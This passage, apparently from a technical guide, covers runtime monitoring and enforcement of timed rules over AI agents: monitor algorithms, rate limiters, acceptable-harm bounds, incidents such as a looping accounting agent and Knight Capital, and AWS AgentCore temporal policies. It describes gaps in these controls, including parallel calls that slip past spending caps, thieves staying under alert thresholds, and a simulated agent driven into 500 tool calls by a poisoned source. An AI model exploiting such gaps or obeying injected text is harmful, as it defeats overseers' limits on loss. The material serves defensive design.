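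Thati and Roşu's procedure gives a verdict at every event without waiting. Basin and colleagues object that it therefore reports a violation even if the awaited event comes next. Ulus leaves out future operators. A monitor that doesn't delay its verdicts would have to track every way the log could continue, and the resources this takes can grow exponentially. But a delayed verdict may come too late to control the system.

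The past-time version of the receipt rule, not((not receipt) since(30,∞) pay), also fails only after 30 minutes have passed, so it doesn't catch a missing receipt any sooner. It needs less memory because it detects only that some payment is overdue. The future version produces a separate verdict for each payment, so if the agent makes 1,000 payments in half an hour without a receipt, 1,000 verdicts are pending.

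Ho and colleagues can monitor any combination of past and future operators in dense time, with memory that doesn't grow with the length of the log. This property is called trace-length independence. They first rewrite the formula so that no operator without a time limit lies inside one with a limit. Take the rule that within 30 minutes of each alert, the agent must make a deployment that comes after some approval:

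always (alert → eventually(0,30) (deploy and once approve)).

The approval may be arbitrarily old, which is a problem inside a 30-minute window. But either it came before the alert or it came less than 30 minutes before the deployment. The formula therefore becomes

always (alert → (eventually(0,30) (deploy and once(0,30) approve)) or ((eventually(0,30) deploy) and once approve)).

Each operator inside a window now has a time limit. The monitor tracks these parts of the formula in a table with one row for each recent event. Each row contains the event's timestamp and the truth values of the parts. Finite automata check the rest of the formula, which has no time limits. Filling in each table entry takes constant work on average, but the size of the automata can be doubly exponential in the size of the formula they check. In theory, the rewriting can also make the formula enormously longer,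 but Ho and colleagues report that the result is often about as long as the original. They give no measured speeds.

A trace-length-independent monitor can still need a lot of memory. Its table must have room for as many events as can occur in its window, so a one-day window at up to 1,000 events a second needs at least 86.4 million rows.

Basin, Bhatt and Traytel propose a stricter requirement in *Almost Event-Rate Independent Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic*. They define the event rate as the number of events with the same timestamp, and call a monitor event-rate independent if its memory doesn't grow with this number. If timestamps are whole days, millions of events can share one. Thati and Roşu's method meets the requirement for formulas about the past. For future operators, no monitor that gives its verdicts in the order of the events can meet it, because such a monitor has to remember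 every event whose verdict is pending.

Their solution is a new kind of verdict, which states that two results will be equal before either is known. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 payments in minute 2040. Each needs a receipt by minute 2070, so either all of them will satisfy the rule or none will. When the second payment arrives, the monitor reports that its verdict will equal the first payment's, and can then delete the second payment from memory. It does the same with the other 998. If minute 2071 comes without a receipt, the monitor reports that the first payment broke the rule, and the reader can infer that the other 999 did too.

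An auditor who only wants to know whether a violation occurred can ignore the equalities, since the earliest violation always gets an ordinary verdict. The monitor still has to number the events within each timestamp, which takes about 20 bits for a million events. Because this number of bits grows logarithmically, Basin and colleagues call their monitor *almost* event-rate independent. Their later version drops the first version's requirement that every future operator have a time limit.

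### Measured speeds

Ulus compared his own tool, Reelay, with MonPoly and Aerial on formulas about the past. Aerial implements the almost event-rate independent method. The table gives the time in seconds for a log of one million steps on a 3.8 GHz processor.

| Condition | Interval | Aerial | MonPoly | Reelay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at certain events, p has held since a q in the interval | [3,6] | 3.4 | 3.1 | 0.26 |
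| | [300,600] | 315.6 | 2.9 | 0.26 |
| p since q, with q very frequent | [1,6] | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.37 |
| | [1,600] | 401.8 | 36.8 | 0.37 |
| q exactly 6 or 600 steps ago, with q very frequent | [6,6] | 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.39 |
| | [600,600] | 294.0 | 15.3 | 10.5 |

The results match what each tool stores. Aerial slows down whenever the interval's bounds grow, because it updates a value for each shift. MonPoly slows down when many matching events fall in the window, because it stores each of them. Reelay merges the marks for these events, so it slows down only for the exact distance, where q holds at every other step and so the marks stay separate.

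On ten more types of rule, with bounds of up to about a thousand steps, MonPoly took between 5 and 10 seconds and Reelay took less than one. Ulus attributes much of this gap to the tools' programming languages, C++ for Reelay and OCaml for MonPoly. He also gives two different times for what appear to be the same Reelay runs, for example 0.396 and 0.168 seconds, so small differences mean little. The test logs have one event per tick, so the comparison doesn't show how Aerial performs when many events share a timestamp, the situation its method is for.

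Reelay's dense-time version is three to five times slower than its discrete version on the same step-by-step log. But it can process a long stretch without changes as a single step. In one test, this reduced a million steps to about 4,000 and cut the dense-time version's running time from 0.86 to 0.02 seconds. The discrete version took 0.22 seconds. The dense-time version would therefore suit a log of conditions that rarely change, such as whether an agent has administrator rights.

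These speeds are all sufficient for most agents. Even the slowest run averaged 0.4 milliseconds per event, and few agents take thousands of actions a second. Memory is more likely to become a problem, especially once rules refer to data.

### The cost of data

If the company limits payments to each supplier, the gate needs one ring per supplier. With k = 100 and 10,000 suppliers, the rings take up 8 megabytes. For a limit on the daily amount, storing one total per minute for each supplier takes about 115 megabytes. The gate can delete a supplier's state once the latest payment to that supplier has left the window, so memory use depends on the number of recently active suppliers, and an agent that can create new suppliers can still increase it.

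The rule "never pay the same invoice twice" has no time limit, so to enforce it, the monitor has to keep the invoice number of every payment the agent has ever made. Basin, Bhatt and colleagues note that this growth in storage is unavoidable when a logic has variables that can take infinitely many values. If the company forbids only a second payment within 90 days, the monitor can delete each invoice number after 90 days.

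MonPoly handles variables by computing and storing a table for each part of a formula, which lists all the values that make that part true. It combines the tables from the smallest part upwards. In the worst case, its memory grows with the length of the log, according to Basin and colleagues' paper on the tool. To avoid recomputing a table for the whole window at each event, MonPoly uses an algorithm that combines the tables with as few operations as possible.

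The tables must be finite, so MonPoly rejects some formulas. One of Basin and colleagues' examples requires a manager to approve every published report within six days:

`publish(r) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY[0,6] approve(m,r)`

MonPoly can't list the violations, because m could be anyone who didn't approve the report. The rule should say that *some* manager approves it, so that each violation consists only of the report. The `-check` option shows whether MonPoly accepts a formula, without running the formula on a log. MonPoly also rejects future operators without a time limit, and it delays each verdict until it has read the events that verdict depends on.

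The largest test that Basin and colleagues describe used Google logs with 26 billion events from two years, an average of about 400 a second. They divided the logs into slices and ran MonPoly on each slice. The company could similarly divide its log by supplier to check a limit on payments to each supplier, but this wouldn't work for a limit on all payments together.

A monitor for such a rich logic is a complicated program, and an error in it could hide violations. VeriMon monitors the same logic, and its developers proved its algorithm correct with the proof assistant Isabelle, which checks every step of a proof. The proof rules out errors in the algorithm, but a verified monitor can still give wrong answers if the log is incomplete or the formula doesn't express the company's policy.

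### When a rule changes during a run

The 30-day notification rule showed that a monitor's stored state is enough for some rule changes but not others. Hublet and colleagues give a general condition for when it is enough. Any two histories that leave the old monitor in equivalent states must also leave the new monitor in equivalent states. Otherwise, the new rule treats two histories differently, but the old state doesn't record which one happened.

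For the approval rules, this means that the company can shorten a time bound but not always lengthen it.

| Change | Is the stored state enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| maximum age from 72 to 24 hours | yes | the monitor has the latest approval's age up to 72 hours |
| maximum age from 24 to 72 hours | not always | an approval 48 hours old and no approval at all can leave the same state |
| minimum age from 24 to 12 hours | yes | the monitor has the earliest approval's age up to 24 hours |
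| minimum age from 12 to 24 hours | not always | approvals 15 and 30 hours old can leave the same state |

A monitor that keeps the actual timestamp can also handle the longer bounds. But one designed to save memory deletes expired approvals, or replaces the timestamp with a single bit once the minimum age has passed. Hublet and colleagues mention Hydra as a tool that stores only this much.

The way a rule is written also affects what its monitor stores. Suppose a deployment needs either an approval or a waiver, and the company later abolishes waivers. A monitor for "once approve or once waive" stores a truth value for each part, so it can continue with "once approve" alone. A monitor for the equivalent formula "once (approve or waive)" stores only whether one of the two happened, not which. Hublet and colleagues' main results concern monitors of this type, which keep a separate state for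 each part of the formula.

Similar reasoning applies to rings. If the company replaces a limit for each supplier with the same limit for all suppliers together, the gate can merge the rings and keep the latest k timestamps. The gate can't do the reverse, because the single ring doesn't record whom the agent paid. Raising the limit is safe if a gate enforced the old one. The ring lacks the older payments, but the gate ensured they came at least w before the latest payment, so they can't count against a new payment.

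For rules with several operators, an algorithm can decide whether a conversion is possible. In discrete time, it may need memory exponential in the length of the formulas. In dense time, the computing resources it needs grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. Hublet and colleagues prove that a conversion exists whenever the algorithm finds that one is possible, but they give no efficient way to compute it and leave implementing it in existing tools to future work. They also mention an earlier algorithm by Yuan that can make some conversions in MonPoly but misses others.

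The company can start the new monitor alongside the old one before the new rule takes effect. If no window reaches back more than 72 hours, the new monitor has all the history the rule depends on after running for 72 hours. The company could also keep the last 72 hours of the log and replay them through the new monitor. Ending all the agent's sessions when the rule changes avoids the problem only for rules that apply within a single session.

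If none of this is possible, or if a crash deletes the state, the gate must start without a history. This is safe for the approval rules, because the gate refuses every deployment until it receives a new approval. But it is unsafe for a rate limit, because an empty ring lets the agent make k payments at once, even if it made k others a minute before. The gate can instead fill the ring with the current time, as if the agent had just made k payments. It then refuses all payments for a period of w (an hour in the company's case) and enforces the limit correctly from then on.

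## Choosing a rate limiter and its numbers for a fast agent

As the company gains suppliers, it raises its limit to ten payments in any hour. A ring of ten timestamps enforces this exactly. But payment services and API gateways often come with simpler limiters, and one set to "10 per hour" can let through up to 20 payments in an hour.

### What common limiters allow

A fixed-window counter limits payments per clock hour. If the limit is ten, the agent can make 20 payments within about a minute, ten at 10:59 and ten at 11:00. It can't make more than 20 in any 60-minute window, because the window overlaps at most two clock hours. To keep every 60-minute window to ten payments, the company would have to set the counter to five. The agent could then make only 120 payments a day, although the rule allows 240.

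A token bucket holds at most b tokens, spends one on each action and gains r tokens an hour. It doesn't need a timer, because it can work out the refill when the agent next proposes a payment:

```
tokens = b
last = starting time

on a proposed payment at time t:
    tokens = min(b, tokens + r × (t − last))
    last = t
    if tokens < 1:
        refuse
    else:
        tokens = tokens − 1
        allow
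```

At the start of any window of length w, the bucket holds at most b tokens, and at most rw more arrive before the window ends. Each payment costs one token and the bucket never goes below zero, so the number of payments N in the window satisfies

$$N \le b + rw.$$

With b = 10 and r = 10 an hour, the bound is 20. An agent with a full bucket can make ten payments at 10:00 and then another every six minutes. With b = 5 and r = 5 an hour, the bound is 10, so the rule holds, but the agent can average only five payments an hour over a long period, half of what the rule allows. A smaller capacity allows a faster refill. With b = 1 and r = 9 an hour, the rule still holds and the agent can average nine payments an hour, but it can never make two at once.

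The bound is slightly too cautious for the company's windows, which exclude one endpoint. With b = 5 and r = 5, an agent that makes five payments at 10:00 can make the next five at 10:12, 10:24, 10:36, 10:48 and 11:00. The tenth payment comes exactly an hour after the first, so no window contains more than nine. The company can therefore raise b to 6. For the same reason, the bucket with b = 10 and r = 10 allows 19 payments in an hour, not 20.

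A weighted two-window counter approximates a sliding window with two counts, one for the current clock hour and one for the previous hour. It treats the previous hour's payments as evenly spread. At 11:15, three quarters of the previous hour still lies within the past 60 minutes, so the estimate is the current count plus 0.75 times the previous hour's count. The gate allows a payment if the estimate, including that payment, is at most ten.

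The estimate can be too high or too low when the payments come in a burst. In this table, the agent made ten payments in the hour from 10:00.

| When it made the ten payments | New payment | Estimate | True count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all at 10:01 | first since 11:00, at 11:03 | 9.5 + 1 = 10.5 | 1 | wrongly refuses |
| all at 10:59 | fifth since 11:00, at 11:30 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 15 | wrongly allows |

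To find the largest error, suppose the previous hour had p payments and a fraction f of the current hour has passed. A counter with limit k lets the current hour's count reach k − p(1 − f). All p earlier payments may still be in the window, so the true count can reach k + pf. With k = 10, an agent that makes ten payments at 10:59 can make one more at 11:06 and another every six minutes until 11:54, or 19 payments in 55 minutes. A token bucket with b = 10 and r = 10 allows the same pattern.

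| Limiter | Most payments in any hour when set to 10 | Setting that keeps the rule | Payments a day at that setting, in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixed-window counter | 20 | 5 | 120 |
| weighted two-window counter | 19 | 5 | 96 |
| token bucket | 19, with b = r = 10 | b = 6, r = 5 | 120 |
| ring | 10 | 10 | 240 |

When set to 5, the weighted counter allows only four payments an hour in the long run, because it blocks a fifth if the agent made any payment in the previous hour.

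The simpler limiters save memory, which matters to a service with millions of customers. But for one agent the ring takes 80 bytes, so the company gains nothing by using an approximation in its own gate. If its payment provider offers only a fixed-window counter, the company can set that counter to ten as a second safeguard and enforce the exact rule itself.

### From acceptable harm to a number

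To choose k and w, the company can start from the harm it would accept before somebody stops a malfunctioning agent. Let T be the time people need to notice the problem and stop the agent. The period T fits inside ⌈T/w⌉ windows of length w, where the brackets mean rounding up, and each window contains at most k actions. The agent can therefore act at most

$$k \times \lceil T/w \rceil$$

times before it stops. The table applies this to the limit of ten an hour, and then adds a cap of 50 payments in any 24 hours.

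| Situation | T | Windows of one hour | Most payments | With the daily cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| somebody is watching | 30 minutes | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| nobody looks until morning | 16 hours | 16 | 160 | 50 |
| nobody looks until the monthly accounts | 30 days | 720 | 7,200 | 1,500 |

The hourly limit determines the result for the half hour, and the daily cap determines it for the two longer periods. For periods in between, combining the two limits can give a tighter bound. In 25 hours the agent can make at most 60 payments, with 50 in the first 24 hours and 10 in the last hour, whereas the daily cap alone would give a bound of 100.

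The daily cap has to use a sliding window too, since a reset at midnight would allow 100 payments in one night.

These limits count payments, but the company presumably cares about money, and a limit on the count doesn't bound the loss unless each payment also has a maximum. If that maximum is $500, the agent can lose at most $5,000 in the half hour and $25,000 overnight, or $80,000 overnight without the daily cap. If the company can bear to lose only $10,000 overnight, it has to lower the daily cap to 20, lower the maximum payment to $200, or have somebody on call at night.

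The length of the window matters as well as the average rate. Limits of one payment every six minutes, ten an hour and 240 a day have the same average rate, but in half an hour they allow 5, 10 and 240 payments respectively. Under the daily limit, the agent can use up the whole day's allowance before anybody reacts. At least one window should therefore be about as short as the company's fastest realistic reaction time.

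### Errors that accumulate

Some failures are isolated errors rather than runaway loops. Suppose each payment has a 0.1% chance of going to the wrong supplier, independently of the others. The expected number of failures among $n$ payments is $0.001n$, and the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.999^n$.

| Payments | Where the number comes from | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
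| 10 | half an hour | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 50 | a night with the daily cap | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| 160 | a night without it | 0.16 | 14.8% |
| 1,500 | a month with the daily cap | 1.5 | 77.7% |
| 7,200 | a month without it | 7.2 | 99.9% |

The daily cap cuts the expected failures in a month from 7.2 to 1.5. But the expected total keeps growing, reaching about 18 after a year at 50 payments a day. A rate limit slows how fast errors accumulate but doesn't cap their total, because the allowance resets in every window.

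To cap the total, the company needs a limit that doesn't reset just because time passes, such as at most 500 payments since a person last reviewed the agent's work. The expected number of failures between two reviews is then at most 0.5, however long the company waits between them. The counting operator UT has the right form for this limit, and its past counterpart counts from the last review.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, because an agent that misreads one invoice may misread the next in the same way. The expected numbers in the table don't depend on this assumption, but the chances in the last column do. If each day instead has a 0.1% chance that all 50 payments go wrong, and no payments go wrong on other days, the expected number of failures in a month is still 1.5. However, the chance of any failure falls to about 3%, and a failure then means 50 wrong payments. A rate limit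 helps more in this case, because it reduces the number of wrong payments the agent can make before people notice.

### Runaway systems and their limits

Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes an accounting agent that failed in this way, based on a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. The agent entered a loop and made more than 15,000 API calls in less than an hour. The loop cost about $50,000 and disrupted live business transactions.

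Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, attributes more details to the same report. The agent was reconciling a financial-services provider's ledger when it found a corrupted empty value. The tool it used to format the record failed, and the agent kept trying to fix the problem. Churchill, whose company runs its own agents, argues that a billing dashboard would have shown the loss only afterwards. He recommends checking a limit before each paid call and, if the agent has reached it, halting the agent and alerting a person.

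The calls cost about $3.30 each, and the agent made more than four a second. With a limit of 200 calls, an example Churchill uses, it would have reached the limit within a minute, after spending about $670. If the limit is 200 an hour and the agent may continue when the window has moved on, it can make 3,200 calls in a 16-hour night, for about $10,700. If it stays halted until somebody restarts it, the cost remains at $670 even if that doesn't happen until morning. For a fast loop, halting reduces the bound on calls from k × ⌈T/w⌉ to k. Neither account gives the agent's normal volume, so we can't tell whether 200 calls would have been enough for its ordinary work.

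Criminals with stolen keys can be even faster. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that one of them made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly a million dollars. A limit on calls works the same way whether the caller is a thief or a malfunctioning agent. These calls cost just under $2 each, so a limit of 1,000 an hour would have kept the loss below $16,000.

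In the best-documented case, on 1 August 2012, a program at the US broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explains how this happened.

Knight's program split each customer order into smaller orders. In an old part of the code, a function counted the shares bought or sold and stopped the program once the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using this old code in 2003, moved the counting function elsewhere in 2005 and didn't retest the code. In July 2012 a technician failed to copy a new version of the program to one of eight servers. The new version reused a setting that activated the old code, and on 1 August that setting activated it on the server that lacked the new version. Without a working count, the server kept sending orders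 after it had filled the customers' orders.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to over 4 million trades in 397 million shares. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million, about $10 million for each of those minutes.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted positions, but no automatic control enforced it. The positions came to about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. If they grew at an even pace, they passed $2 million within the first second.

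Having people watch was no substitute for an automatic stop at Knight. An internal system sent 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read such messages. At the opening, senior employees saw the positions grow, but their monitoring tool didn't display the limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight took 45 minutes to stop, so having somebody watch may not justify setting T at 30 minutes.

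*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010), the SEC's market-access rule, already required brokers to have controls that keep orders above pre-set credit or capital thresholds from reaching the market. Knight was the first broker to face enforcement under the rule and paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

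The rule doesn't give numbers. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) leaves the threshold to the broker's business judgment. The broker should be able to show why it chose the threshold, how the threshold meaningfully limits its exposure, and how it checks that the number is still appropriate. Brokers must also reject orders that are too large, either singly or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. The company could keep a similar record for its agent, with its estimates of T, the largest acceptable loss and the agent's normal volume.

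A limit that is too high to matter can count as a failing. FINRA, which supervises US brokers, lists "unreasonable" capital thresholds and daily limits among the findings in its *Market Access Rule*.

Few experiments have tested such limits on AI agents. SC Media reported that in 2026 the security company Forcepoint simulated a research agent that reads a poisoned source. Each answer from the source suggested further topics, and the agent followed its instructions to investigate them. The agent made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10 when it had no call budget or recursion limit, compared with one call costing $0.02 when it had limits.

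The difference between 500 calls and one is weak evidence for the effect of a call budget, because the protected agent also had a limit on recursion depth and a circuit breaker, which stops a run when the number of subtasks grows too fast. Any of the three may have stopped it. The simulation capped calls at 500, so the unprotected agent might have continued indefinitely. The price of $0.02 a call was an assumption, and Forcepoint hadn't seen this attack in the real world. A useful follow-up would test each limit separately and include honest sources with many related topics, because a guard that stops all research after one call would score just as well in this comparison.

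### Slow loops

One objection to rate limits is that they catch only fast failures. Suppose the agent pays the same $400 invoice once an hour. It makes 24 payments a day, which is within both the hourly limit and the daily cap. After 30 days it has made 720 payments and lost almost $288,000.

The company can add a rule with a longer window, limit the amount of money, or look at what the agent is paying for. If the agent makes no other payments, the loop ends as follows.

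| Additional rule | First payment it refuses | Time since the first payment | Paid by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| at most 300 payments in any 30 days | the 301st | 12.5 days | $120,000 |
| at most $20,000 in any 30 days | the 51st | 50 hours | $20,000 |
| never pay the same invoice twice | the 2nd | 1 hour | $400 |

The last rule is by far the best for this loop, but it works only if the company foresaw the kind of mistake and the log identifies the invoice. If the agent invents a new invoice number each time, the rule never applies. In that case, it would help to check payments against the invoices the company received. The SEC faulted Knight for lacking a similar control, which would have compared the orders leaving its program with those that had entered it.

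Adding more windows makes a slow loop less harmful but doesn't prevent it. With a limit of 300 payments in 30 days, a loop that pays nine times a day can run forever. The limit with the lowest average rate determines how fast a loop can run indefinitely without a refusal. The company can lower that rate only as far as the agent's ordinary work allows, and it relies on human reviews to catch slower loops.

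Some loops keep a steady pace but become more expensive. SC Media quotes an example from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks. An agent rereads a growing conversation at every turn, so the first turn may cost about $0.001 and the hundredth about $0.50. No single request reaches a rate limit, but many such sessions together cost hundreds of dollars.

If the cost rises evenly, 100 turns cost about $25. A limit of 100 calls an hour would allow all of them. If they all fall within the same hour, a limit of $5 an hour would allow the first 44 turns and refuse the 45th. A limit on a sum weighted by cost therefore allows fewer calls as they become more expensive.

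A token bucket can enforce such a limit if each action removes one token for each cent it costs. The earlier derivation still holds, so the total cost in a window is at most b + rw. The bucket has to hold enough tokens for the most expensive action the company wants to allow, or that action will always be rejected.

The price of a model call depends on the length of the answer, which nobody knows beforehand. The gate can reserve the highest possible price before the call and return the difference afterwards. If it recorded the price only after the call, an agent could exceed the limit by starting 100 calls at once. Knight's position limits had a comparable gap, because they did not count orders that Knight had sent but not yet completed.

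Sums don't help against someone who knows the limits and stays below them. Help Net Security reports that one group of key thieves tested stolen keys with requests too small to set off the victims' alerts. In such cases the company needs rules about who may act and for what purpose. The rate limit only bounds the damage if those rules fail.

### Bursts of legitimate work

The opposite complaint is that rate limits block useful work. For example, 25 invoices arrive at 09:00 at the end of the month, and the agent is ready to pay them all at once.

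| Limiter, with a setting that keeps the rule | When the agent makes the payments | Last payment |
|---|---|---|
| ring, k = 10 | ten at 09:00, ten at 10:00, five at 11:00 | 11:00 |
| token bucket, b = 6, r = 5 | six at 09:00, then one every 12 minutes | 12:48 |
| fixed-window counter set to 5 | five each hour from 09:00 | 13:00 |

If the invoices are due next week, none of these delays matters. A delay can do harm when the action is a repair. Suppose the agent has deployed a faulty version to 12 servers and has to restore the old version on each. With a limit of ten restorations an hour, two servers would run the faulty version for another hour. The company should give such repairs a separate, higher limit but shouldn't exempt them, because an agent can get stuck in a loop of restoring and redeploying.

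Old logs can show how often a limit would interfere with ordinary work. If the agent made six payments in its busiest hour of the past three months, a limit of ten leaves some room for growth. If it made 25, the limit of ten derived from the acceptable harm is too low for ordinary work. Raising k to 25 would also raise the possible loss in half an hour from $5,000 to $12,500. The company could keep the possible loss at $5,000 by lowering the maximum payment from $500 to $200, if its suppliers' invoices are small enough.

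It could also keep the limit and let a person lift it temporarily. Brokers make temporary changes like this during the trading day. FINRA's *Market Access* criticises firms that have no procedure for approving such changes beforehand, recording the reasons, and making sure the thresholds return to their old values.

A timed rule can take care of the return. Let "raise" be an event that the gate records when an authorised person approves a higher limit, and let n be the number of payments in the past hour, including the present one. With timestamps in whole minutes, the rules are

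pay and n > 10 → once[0,119] raise,

pay → n ≤ 30.

The higher limit ends automatically two hours after the approval. On the morning with 25 invoices, one approval lets the agent pay them all at 09:00. The second rule and the cap of 50 payments in any 24 hours still apply during those two hours, so a mistaken approval can lead to at most 50 payments in a day. The ring has to keep 50 timestamps instead of ten so that the gate can check all three limits.

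A person who sees only a count of payments can't easily tell whether the agent is stuck in a loop or the morning is just busy. The request for a higher limit should therefore list the waiting payments, so that the person can see whether they are for 25 different invoices or the same one 25 times. As with file digests and deadlines, the agent shouldn't supply this list itself.

People may also stop reading the requests if too many arrive. The company can use its old logs to estimate how many there will be before it turns the gate on. If the agent exceeded ten payments an hour on two mornings a month, somebody can examine each request properly. If it did so every day, the company should first find out why, and then either pay small recurring invoices under a separate limit or accept a higher k.

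## Blocking an agent's action before it runs

A gate enforces the limit of ten payments an hour by refusing the eleventh. It can't make an engineer acknowledge an alert within five minutes, because when the engineer does nothing, there is no action to refuse. A monitor can detect violations of both rules.

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) shows that gates that monitor a program and stop it just before an action that would break a rule can enforce only safety properties. Whether a gate blocks an action depends only on the log so far, so a rule whose violations never show up in a finite log would never trigger it.

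A gate still can't enforce some safety properties. Basin, Jugé, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2013), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, separate the events that a gate can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time. A gate can enforce a rule by refusing actions only if the events it can't prevent never turn a log that satisfies the rule into one that violates it. Suppose an alert comes at 09:10. At 09:15 the log still satisfies the five-minute rule, but the clock tick at 09:16, which the gate can't prevent, causes a violation.

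| Rule | Event that completes a violation | Can a gate keep the rule by refusing? |
|---|---|---|
| approval between 24 and 72 hours old | a deployment | yes |
| at most ten payments in any hour | a payment | yes |
| acknowledgement within 5 minutes | a clock tick | no |
| receipt within 30 minutes | a clock tick | no |
| at most 30 minutes of administrator rights in 8 hours | a clock tick while the agent has the rights | no, it must also be able to withdraw the rights |

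### Enforcers that act before a deadline

To keep a deadline, an enforcer has to take action itself before time runs out. In *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement*, Hublet, Lima and colleagues (2024) describe an enforcer for MFOTL rules that can suppress actions and also cause them, even when the program it controls is idle. They tested it on rules based on the EU's data protection law.

An enforcer could satisfy the alert rule by writing an acknowledgement into the log at 09:14. The formula would then be true, although no engineer had looked at the alert. The company should therefore rewrite the rule so that the enforcer's action is a real remedy:

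always (alert → eventually[0,5] (ack or stop)).

Here "stop" means the agent has stopped. If stopping takes up to 20 seconds and the enforcer's timer can go off 10 seconds late, the enforcer has to set it to go off 30 seconds before the deadline. For an alert at 09:10:00, the timer has to be set for 09:14:30.

A sudden stop can do harm too, for example when the agent has deployed a new version to six of twelve servers. The enforcer may first have to restore the old version. If that takes three minutes in total, the engineer has only 1 minute and 50 seconds to respond before the enforcer begins.

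The company can also link the deadline to an action that a gate can refuse:

deploy → not((not ack) since(5,∞) alert).

This rule blocks deployments while an alert is overdue. It doesn't make anybody acknowledge the alert, but it keeps the agent from changing more servers in the meantime. Similarly, a gate could refuse new payments while an earlier payment has gone more than 30 minutes without a receipt. All payments without a receipt would then fall within the same half hour, so the hourly limit would allow at most ten of them.

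### One tool call, step by step

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, offers a way to block actions that break timed rules in AgentCore, its platform for running AI agents. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes rules that depend on what an agent did earlier in a session. Companies write these rules in Dogwood, a language AWS released in August 2026. Dogwood extends Cedar, an older AWS language for rules that apply to each request separately. Dogwood's core is a subset of MFOTL, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026).

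The agent reaches its tools through a gateway outside its own code. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains what happens at each call. For a payment, the steps are:

1. The agent's software sends the gateway a request with the tool's name, the payee, the amount and a session ID.
2. The policy engine looks up the earlier events of that session that matter to the rules.
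3. The engine evaluates the rules on this history and the new request.
4. If the answer is no, the gateway refuses the call and the payment tool never runs.
5. If the answer is yes, the tool runs, and the gateway adds the result to the history.

A single call can leave several events in the history. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* distinguishes three.

| Event | When the gateway records it | Data |
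|---|---|---|
| request | when it authorises the call | inputs |
| response | when the tool returns successfully | inputs and outputs |
| error | when a policy refuses the call or the tool returns an error | inputs |

A rule has to name the event it refers to, such as the request for a payment or the response to it. Seconds or minutes may pass between the two, and until the response arrives, the payment counts toward the agent's spending only if the rule refers to the request.

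### When parallel calls all pass

Agents often make several tool calls at once. InfoQ describes an example from AWS in which an agent with a $5,000 cap requests three $2,000 transfers before any has finished. One version of the rule adds the new transfer to the total of completed transfers, and the other adds up the requested transfers.

| Transfer | Completed transfers plus this one | Requests, including this one |
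|---|---|---|
| first | $2,000, allow | $2,000, allow |
| second | $2,000, allow | $4,000, allow |
| third | $2,000, allow | $6,000, refuse |

The first version lets the agent transfer $6,000. With 100 parallel transfers, it would let through $200,000. It works correctly if the agent waits for each transfer to finish, so a test that makes one call at a time won't reveal the fault.

Counting requests isn't enough if several copies of the gate make decisions at the same time. Suppose two copies each read a total of $2,000, each approve another $2,000, and only then write to the history. Each copy calculated $4,000, but the total is $6,000. The gate must therefore read the history, decide and record the request as one indivisible step. AWS does this by allowing only one authorisation at a time in each session, though the tools can still run in parallel.

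The race also affects rules about approvals. An example in AWS's documentation limits each approval to one transfer by requiring that no transfer has *completed* since the approval. If the agent requested two transfers together, both would meet this condition. Replacing "completed" with "requested" would block every transfer, because the history already includes the current request.

The company can avoid the problem by giving each approval its own number and requiring every payment request to include it. The gate refuses a request if an earlier one had the same number, so when two parallel payments use the same approval, only the first goes through.

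AWS also gives a rule that blocks a transfer if another one completed within the past minute. Two parallel transfers can get past this rule too. A safer check for the company's spacing rule refuses a payment when the past hour contains more than one payment request, again counting the current one.

### Refused and failed calls

A refused payment moves no money, so it shouldn't count towards a limit on payments. Suppose the limit is $5,000 a day and the agent asks to pay $50,000 because it misplaced a decimal point. If the refused request counted, the gate would block every payment for the next 24 hours. According to its schema, AgentCore records a request event for each *authorised* request, which suggests that refused calls don't count. The company can test this by sending an oversized request and then a small one.

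Failed calls are harder to judge, because a payment tool may report a timeout even though the bank made the payment. The gate should keep counting the payment until the bank confirms that no money moved. This can block legitimate work. For example, after two failed transfers of $2,000 under a $5,000 cap, the agent can't make a third until the bank confirms that at least one of the first two didn't go through.

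Counting only successful calls would also miss an agent that keeps retrying a broken tool. If none of the looping accounting agent's calls had succeeded, a count of response events would have stayed at zero.

Refusals can have their own limit. An agent that is refused ten times within five minutes may be looking for a gap in the rules, or may not have understood why the gate refused it. In AgentCore, the rule would count error events, which tool failures also produce, so ten failures of a broken tool would reach the limit too. AWS's example rule, which blocks transfers for three minutes after a refused balance lookup, would likewise block them after a lookup that failed for technical reasons.

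### Writing the company's rules in Dogwood

Dogwood's main operators correspond to the window operators used so far.

| Dogwood | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `formerly within 1h` p | once[0,60] p |
| p `since within 1h` q | p since[0,60] q |
| `count` | the number of matching events in a window |
| `sum` | the total of an input, such as the amount, over those events |

A count or sum includes the present request if it matches, so a rule with a limit of three calls has to refuse when the count is greater than three. As in MonPoly, each event's position, `tp(t)`, keeps two identical payments separate.

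A rule that lets the agent deploy a version within 24 hours of its approval looks like this:

```
permit (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"Deploy", resource)
when temporal {
    formerly within 24h AgentCore::Action::"Review"::response{
        eventResource: resource,
        input.version: context.input.version,
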